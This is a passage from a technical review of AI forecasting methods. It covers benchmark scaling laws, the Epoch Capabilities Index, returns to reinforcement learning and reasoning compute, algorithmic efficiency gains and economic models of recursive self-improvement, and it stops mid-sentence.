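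These results hold under favourable conditions. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those runs made the fit unstable. All their models were base models trained with one recipe. When they switched from a mixture of web text, code and mathematics to web text alone, the models dropped to chance on code and mathematics, so a curve fitted to one mixture can fail to predict scores for another.

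### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Few outsiders can afford to train 130 models, but hundreds of models are public. Their developers used different data and methods, so compute alone is a poor predictor of their relative performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of general capability derived from the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

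"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the few underlying factors that best explain them. The first factor, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together explained about 97%. Within a family, the first factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate that varied between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but only 0.13 in OPT, an earlier Meta family.

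Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve from the three factors to a harder test, using only weaker models, and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The weaker models were generally the 47 with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and for the two arithmetic tasks the cutoff was a quarter of that. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on the stronger models in percentage points:

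| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Some of the apparent jumps in benchmark scores were steep but smooth curves that earlier studies had sampled at too few points. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, and the formulas still predicted well. On AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks such as operating software, results from weaker models were enough to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 to within about 1.5 points.

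An error of 10 points is still large, and the method needs the new model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks because it predicts one test from others. To forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the three factors from compute, and that relation differs from one model family to another. Ruan and colleagues also don't correct for benchmark questions that leaked into training data.

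### The best score a budget can buy

Post-training also makes scores vary, because many developers start from the same base model and end up with very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a "capability boundary", the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute.

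Zhang and colleagues used quantile regression to fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. This method penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, whereas an ordinary fit penalises both equally. As a result, about 98% of models lie beneath the curve. At $10^{24}$ operations, the curve is at 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

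They then fitted the curve to models from a period of a few months and checked it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, new models kept exceeding the old boundary, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. The test is fairly easy to pass, since even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Zhang and colleagues also restricted the test to levels of compute that both periods covered, so it shows how well the boundary holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

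Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Pretraining loss should therefore predict scores on knowledge tests better than scores on reasoning tests.

### Predictors that learn from other training runs

The previous methods all assume a particular shape of curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network to extrapolate. Its inputs are a model's scores so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, rather than the average loss over those tokens. The network learned from 144 public training runs, each scored on 66 tasks.

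The network predicted the scores over the last 80% of a new run from the first 20%, with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves fitted from loss to accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues had given them the true later losses. The curves' error was about four times as large as usual on model families that differed from those used to fit them.

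Much of the network's advantage over the fitted curve came from the shape of past score curves. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a version without token probabilities and 3.6 for the fitted curve. Token probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, where the errors were 0.5, 0.9 and 4.0 points respectively.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that appears before a model can solve any of the problems. They ran each model on worked solutions by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and recorded how well the model predicted each token. They calculated 80 statistics from these predictions, such as how often the model gave the expert's token the highest probability, with extra weight on rare words. They then learned which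 combination of statistics best ranked models on some benchmarks and used it to rank models on others.

For 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with only 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The web-text correlation is far weaker than the −0.93 that Huang and colleagues found between compression and scores in 2024, but they tested base models on texts that matched the subjects of the benchmarks. Patel and colleagues also used the statistics to forecast accuracy during training over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

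### How often scaling is regular

These results seem hard to reconcile with *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. It plotted scores against loss for each of the study's 46 tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth way that the usual formula requires. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or suddenly began to improve.

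The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between training corpora. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two corpora using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on web text, models trained on one corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the other. The order was the opposite when they measured loss on computer code.

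They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three behaved differently from one study to the other. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Much of the disagreement comes down to which cases each study included. Krajewski and colleagues tested 12 well-known benchmarks, trained on data that suited them, and dropped the runs near chance. The 46 tasks were more varied, and many of the irregular ones would probably have failed one of those conditions. A forecast is most likely to work when

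- the small models already score clearly above chance,
- the training data cover the subject of the test and don't change with scale,
- the format and scoring of the test stay the same, and
- the small models span a wide range of losses.

Averaging over many questions or tasks also helps, because irregularities partly cancel out. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may solve some of the problems they found. They also drew all their data from two projects.

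Even the successful forecasts cover only about one to two years of compute growth, and none were tested on a frontier model. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, a 6.7-fold extrapolation covers about 16 months and an 18-fold one about two years. The network of Hu and colleagues extrapolates fivefold within a single run, which is equivalent to 14 months at that rate.

### One index from many benchmarks

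A single benchmark is a poor thing to forecast over several years, because models score near zero on it at first and near 100% soon afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (K_i - B_j)}}$$

$K_i$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $B_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

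| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores and not dates or compute. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through shared opponents. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single score.

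Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using a simpler least-squares fit. Their dataset contained 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

The ECI's main advantage for forecasting is that it provides a long series that doesn't saturate. It also reflects post-training, which pretraining loss leaves out, and depends little on which benchmarks it includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an index built from a different set of benchmarks, and that index has a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions.

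The index also correlates with a more concrete measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

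A model's ECI is a single number, so it can't show where the model is strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which inflates the index, and a model's ECI can change when Epoch AI adds new results.

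Using an ECI forecast to predict something useful, such as a benchmark score, is harder still. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to have an ECI of 160 and wants to predict its score on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and an estimated difficulty of 165. The formula gives 26%. If the true difficulty is 155, it gives 74%. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models have scored well on them yet, and these are the benchmarks forecasters most want to predict.

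## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers also use compute to improve a model's abilities after pretraining. They train it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. They also have the model write out long reasoning before it answers, which takes additional compute each time someone uses it.

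In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several answers to each problem, often 16, and a program checks them. Training then makes the tokens of better-than-average answers more probable and those of worse-than-average answers less probable. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none is better or worse than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

AI developers initially used little compute for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1, its first reasoning model, to o3.

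### A curve with a ceiling

Pretraining loss follows a power law, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers, $R$, after reinforcement learning compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The efficiency term $b$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the longest run, the fitted value of $b$ is 1.70, which means the model has made 9% of its gain at a quarter of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 91% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 98% at ten times.

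They held out 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) out of the fit, because the success rate rises fast in that period and doesn't yet follow the curve. They then tried a grid of ceilings and midpoints, found the best $b$ for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

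For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training stayed close to the actual results up to 100,000. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, whereas a power law fitted to the same points predicted an impossible ceiling of 1.0. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit up to 16,000 GPU-hours held to 45,000. These extrapolations are two- to threefold, far shorter than the best ones for pretraining loss.

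Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A better training objective, larger batches, a larger model, and allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, although longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress. Other choices mainly changed how quickly performance improved. These included how the program averages and rescales rewards, the order and selection of problems, and whether answers reach the training chips in a steady stream or in blocks.

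These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions had about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Even the change in precision made little difference to the smaller model in this test. The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems, so it isn't a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve with a better model or new problems.

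### What repeated attempts alone would give

Developers often plot the gains from longer reasoning as accuracy against the logarithm of compute. OpenAI introduced o1 with two such charts, one for training and one for reasoning, and both showed roughly straight lines. A straight line means each additional percentage point requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, going from 20% to 80% takes a thousand times the compute.

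Simply trying again gives a similar line. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a correct answer. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k \approx 1 - e^{-pk}$$

For one problem this is a steep S-curve on a logarithmic axis. A benchmark has problems of many difficulties, so its score is an average of many such curves, each with its rise in a different place. Suppose the values of $p$ are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$. The slope of the average score is then

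$$\frac{d\,(\text{score})}{d \ln k} = \frac{e^{-k p_{\min}} - e^{-k p_{\max}}}{\ln (p_{\max}/p_{\min})}$$

When $k$ is well above $1/p_{\max}$ and well below $1/p_{\min}$, the top of the fraction is close to 1, so the slope is constant. The last column below takes $p$ from 0.0001 to 1:

| Attempts | All problems have $p = 0.01$ | Mixed difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% |
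| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 98% |

The score on the mixed benchmark rises by about 24 points per tenfold increase through the middle of its range, although the model does not get better at a single attempt.

Real curves look much like this. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many problems models solve with repeated attempts, and found S-curves that had similar slopes within a model family but started at different points. The hardest problems determine the far end of the curve. If the number of problems with success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^{c-1}$ for small $p$, the share still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls as

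$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-pk}\,p^{c-1}\,dp \;\propto\; k^{-c}$$

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how repeated sampling can produce a power law even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord concludes that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis can't show whether a model is reasoning well or using brute force. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but nobody could check this from OpenAI's charts because their compute axes had no numbers. The comparison with brute force assumes a reliable checker. Without one, a model that must submit a single answer also has to recognise the right one, which takes some skill.

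A chart can also make two models hard to compare if they used different amounts of compute. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored 76% to 88% and o1 at most 32%. But compared with the lowest-compute version of o1, the low-compute version of o3 used more than ten times as much reasoning compute, and the high-compute version used more than a thousand times as much, at about $3,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord suggests plotting each model over a range of compute, next to curves for brute force and for people. A better method would appear as a steeper slope or a higher plateau, while a shift to the left would only mean that the model needed less compute, by a constant factor, to reach the same scores.

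### Why reinforcement learning works after pretraining

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model reads a list of values, each 1 or −1, and gives their product. A share $q$ of the training examples work through the list one value at a time, and the rest give only the final answer. A model learns the single steps easily, but it probably needs exponentially many examples to learn to give the answer directly.

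After pretraining, the model imitates this mixture. With probability $q$ it writes out the working and gets the answer right. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, the developer trains the model again on only its correct answers. These include all of the worked answers and half of the guesses, so the new share of worked answers is

$$q' = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)/2} = \frac{2q}{1+q}, \qquad \frac{q'}{1-q'} = 2\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

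The odds of a worked answer double in every round. This also explains why answers get longer during reinforcement learning.

A model that always outputs its most likely next token starts to show the working once $q$ exceeds 1/3. Its first token is the first value in the list, which could begin the working or be a guess. The working is the more likely continuation when $q > (1-q)/2$, which simplifies to $q > 1/3$. If 1% of the examples initially contain working, six rounds are enough to pass this threshold, and if one in a million does, 19 are enough.

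A transformer trained on lists of 50 values, with step-by-step working in a quarter of the examples, was still at chance after about 10 million training sequences. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%, but it could not have replaced pretraining, because an untrained model has less than one chance in $10^{15}$ of writing 50 correct steps. Rewarding only the final answer would reward half of all guesses without showing the model how to do the calculation. Pretraining failed to teach the working for seven-digit multiplication when 10% of the examples included it, and reinforcement learning failed too.

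Tsilivis and colleagues proved their result for a chain of simple linear predictors, assuming that the pretraining text contains correct worked solutions. This assumption is plausible for school mathematics but less so for research problems that nobody has solved. In their experiments, which go beyond the theory, a small Llama model trained on school mathematics reached the accuracy achieved by training on full worked solutions, then kept improving, with answers unlike its training examples.

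### New abilities or old ones

One theory is that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing behaviour more common. Yue and colleagues (2025) support this view with their finding that trained models do better on the first attempt, but base models often catch up when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found evidence against it. Their models knew two operations separately and learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities depends on what the base model can already do.

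Qu trained small models on two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. The test problems required two to four operations in a row. Before reinforcement learning, some models also saw a few examples of such combinations. The table gives the results for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Combinations seen | First attempt, before | Within 64 attempts, before | First attempt, after | Within 64 attempts, after |
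|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6% | 18% | 45% | 48% |
| 300 | 75% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

All three versions performed each single operation perfectly. The version in the first row never solved a whole problem, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. In the second row, reinforcement learning greatly increased the number of problems solved within 64 attempts, which looks like a new ability. In the third row, it mostly made the model more reliable. However, a model that scores 0% on a test may still be able to solve some problems. A Gemma model also began at 0% on the test and reached 48% on the first attempt, because it had occasionally solved 6 of 2,000 training problems.

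In larger models, reinforcement learning can either reduce or increase coverage, the share of problems a model solves within many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, the trained model usually did better than the base model on the first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, the first-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. They also prove that making existing strategies more or less common can raise or lower coverage, so wider coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy.

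Much of the dispute is therefore about how often a model must solve a problem to count as able to solve it. Forecasters don't need to settle this, because users won't pay for a million attempts. If training turns a one-in-a-million success into a reliable one, the model's useful abilities have grown.

### Returns measured in 2026

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how pretraining affects the returns to reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their formula for the first-attempt score is

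$$R = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $f(L)$ is the score at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and depends only on the pretraining loss. The slope $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size.

More pretraining therefore raises both a model's starting score and its gain from additional reinforcement learning. Suppose one model scores 40% at the reference compute and gains 6 points per tenfold increase, while a better-pretrained one scores 50% and gains 8. After a hundredfold increase, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 14. In the chess models, the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of reinforcement learning to −0.99 at $10^{20}$. Shen and colleagues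 found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 versions of a one-billion-parameter model.

The best share of compute to devote to reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model was best. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. The share solved within 16 attempts hardly rose, except for the smallest models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a better result for a commercial model, whose scores on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, both for one attempt and for 16. Its accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly.

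A straight-line trend can't continue forever, and early results don't show when it will end. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise finds that returns depend on how the base model and the set of problems interact, as well as on total compute.

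In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times the reasoning compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. If that ratio holds at every scale, ten times the reinforcement learning compute gives only as much gain as about three times the reasoning compute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Models can also learn to reason more briefly. Meta penalised long reasoning when training Muse Spark. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again.

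### Forecasting from pretraining curves alone

The chess results give some support to forecasts based on pretraining loss. If future models get the same reinforcement learning, the ones with lower loss should still score higher. But models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability, so a forecaster also needs to predict how much compute developers will use for reinforcement learning and how good their training methods and problems will be.

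A trend measured while reinforcement learning was growing from a low base may also overstate later gains. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase would add only about a third to total training compute. After a 27-fold increase, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pretraining, and the next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon. Khatri and colleagues found higher ceilings with better recipes, which suggests that improving recipes could offset some of the slowdown.

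Forecasts of benchmark scores should also state how much reasoning the model may use. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about three years. The reasoning available for each task will grow more slowly than total capacity if people give the models more tasks.

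## How research effort turns into efficiency

Forecasts of effective compute depend heavily on how fast research raises compute efficiency. Outsiders can count chips and estimate budgets, but they have to infer efficiency gains by comparing models.

### Measuring a gain

The usual measure is how much compute an old training method would need to match a new one. If the old method needs $C$ operations to reach some loss and the new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is 4. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function $f(C)$, because it may depend on the size of the run. Suppose the reducible loss falls as $K_1C^{-k_1}$ with the old method and as $K_2C^{-k_2}$ with the new one. The new method with $C/f$ operations matches the old one with $C$ when

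$$f(C) = \left(\frac{K_1}{K_2}\right)^{1/k_2} C^{\,1-k_1/k_2}$$

The efficiency gain is the same at every scale if the old and new scaling exponents are equal. If the old exponent is 0.06 and the new one is 0.09, the gain grows tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute.

Early estimates used a single multiplier that grew over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight or nine months. But it is hard to separate the effects of better methods and more compute in historical data, because later models had both. As Gundlach and colleagues note, Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could shrink the estimate about tenfold.

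### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They took a small modern transformer, switched one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM (the leading type of language network before the transformer), reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain for small models was less than a hundredfold.

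They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell more steeply, so its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Stripping a transformer of its post-2017 improvements hardly changed its slope. Extending the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives these gains:

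| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with the 2020 split of parameters and data | 352 |
| From the 2020 split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes become more valuable as compute grows, and they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Much of what looked like steady research progress may therefore have come from growth in compute, which increased the gains from two old discoveries.

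The 352 figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations could account for the difference.

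When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested changes in training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text corpus, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ operations. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a far larger crawl. Losses on different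 corpora aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

At $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better models helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the total is 44, or about 1.9-fold a year. The small factor for models fits the finding that changes since the transformer add little in small runs.

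Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, and a small experiment can't measure that. Data quality may also matter more for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text. A frontier developer that filtered very strictly would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which would hurt performance. The benchmark scores were also noisy, and the experiment left out text written by models.

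### A model of research

To forecast efficiency, one also needs to know how it responds to research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is compute efficiency, $R$ is research input (researchers and the compute for their experiments) and $\delta$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the rate of discovery, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. A positive $\phi$ means that past discoveries help with new ones, and a negative $\phi$ means that the easy ideas have gone. The returns parameter combines the two:

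$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

**Constant effort.** Dividing the first equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $\delta R^{\lambda}A^{\phi-1}$. If $\phi$ is below 1 and $R$ doesn't change, growth slows as $A$ rises, and each doubling takes $2^{1-\phi}$ times as long as the one before.

**Exponentially growing effort.** If $R$ grows at a steady rate $g_R$, the growth of efficiency settles at the rate $g_A$ where more effort exactly offsets harder problems. That requires $\lambda g_R = (1-\phi)g_A$, so

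$$g_A = r\,g_R$$

Each doubling of research input then gives $r$ doublings of efficiency.

**Effort that grows with efficiency.** Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the research those chips can do. Then $R$ is proportional to $A$, and

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda+\phi}$$

The growth rate is now proportional to $A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$. It rises with $A$ if $\lambda+\phi > 1$, or equivalently if $r > 1$. Each doubling takes $2^{1-\lambda-\phi}$ times as long as the one before.

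The table sets $\lambda$ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. In the middle column, research input doubles every year:

| $r$ | $\phi$ | Successive doublings, constant effort | Doubling time in the long run, growing effort | Successive doublings, effort rising with $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 12, 48, 192 months | 24 months | 12, 24, 48 months |
| 1 | 0 | 12, 24, 48 months | 12 months | 12, 12, 12 months |
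| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 17, 24 months | 6 months | 12, 8.5, 6 months |

In the bottom-right cell, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the model must fail before then, but progress could speed up a great deal first.

### What the data say about r

Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that steady progress took ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which puts $\phi$ well below 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the estimates of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) suggest the same for software. These results make acceleration under constant human effort unlikely. They don't settle what happens when AI does the research, because $r$ can exceed 1 while $\phi$ is below 1, as in the last row of the table.

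The usual way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year, that the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Taking 2.5-fold for staff, and the growth in chips for the other two-thirds of spending, gives research input growing threefold a year. The answer then depends on the estimate of efficiency growth:

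| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | all of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026) | all of training | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These estimates fall on both sides of 1. The figure for research input is also rough, because headcounts include people who don't do research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute labs use to run AI models as research assistants.

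In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers a bias in estimates of $r$. If a method's value grows with scale, past growth in compute has inflated the measured efficiency gains, and therefore $r$. That boost would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed, as it is by definition in a software intelligence explosion, where progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

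In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would need $10^{26}$ to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3. To remove the bias, the company should train the 2026 methods with only $10^{25}$ operations. If the 2025 methods need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

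Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare models made only months apart, and compute grows little in that time. But even in this example, the correction lowers $r$ by about a quarter, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures needed to make the correction.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

The third case in the model assumes that more AI labour is as good as more of everything. But researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If AI multiplies research labour while the compute for experiments stays fixed, the effect depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which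 is high when a lab can easily make do with more of one and less of the other. For a lab where the two start out equally important, research input would rise as follows:

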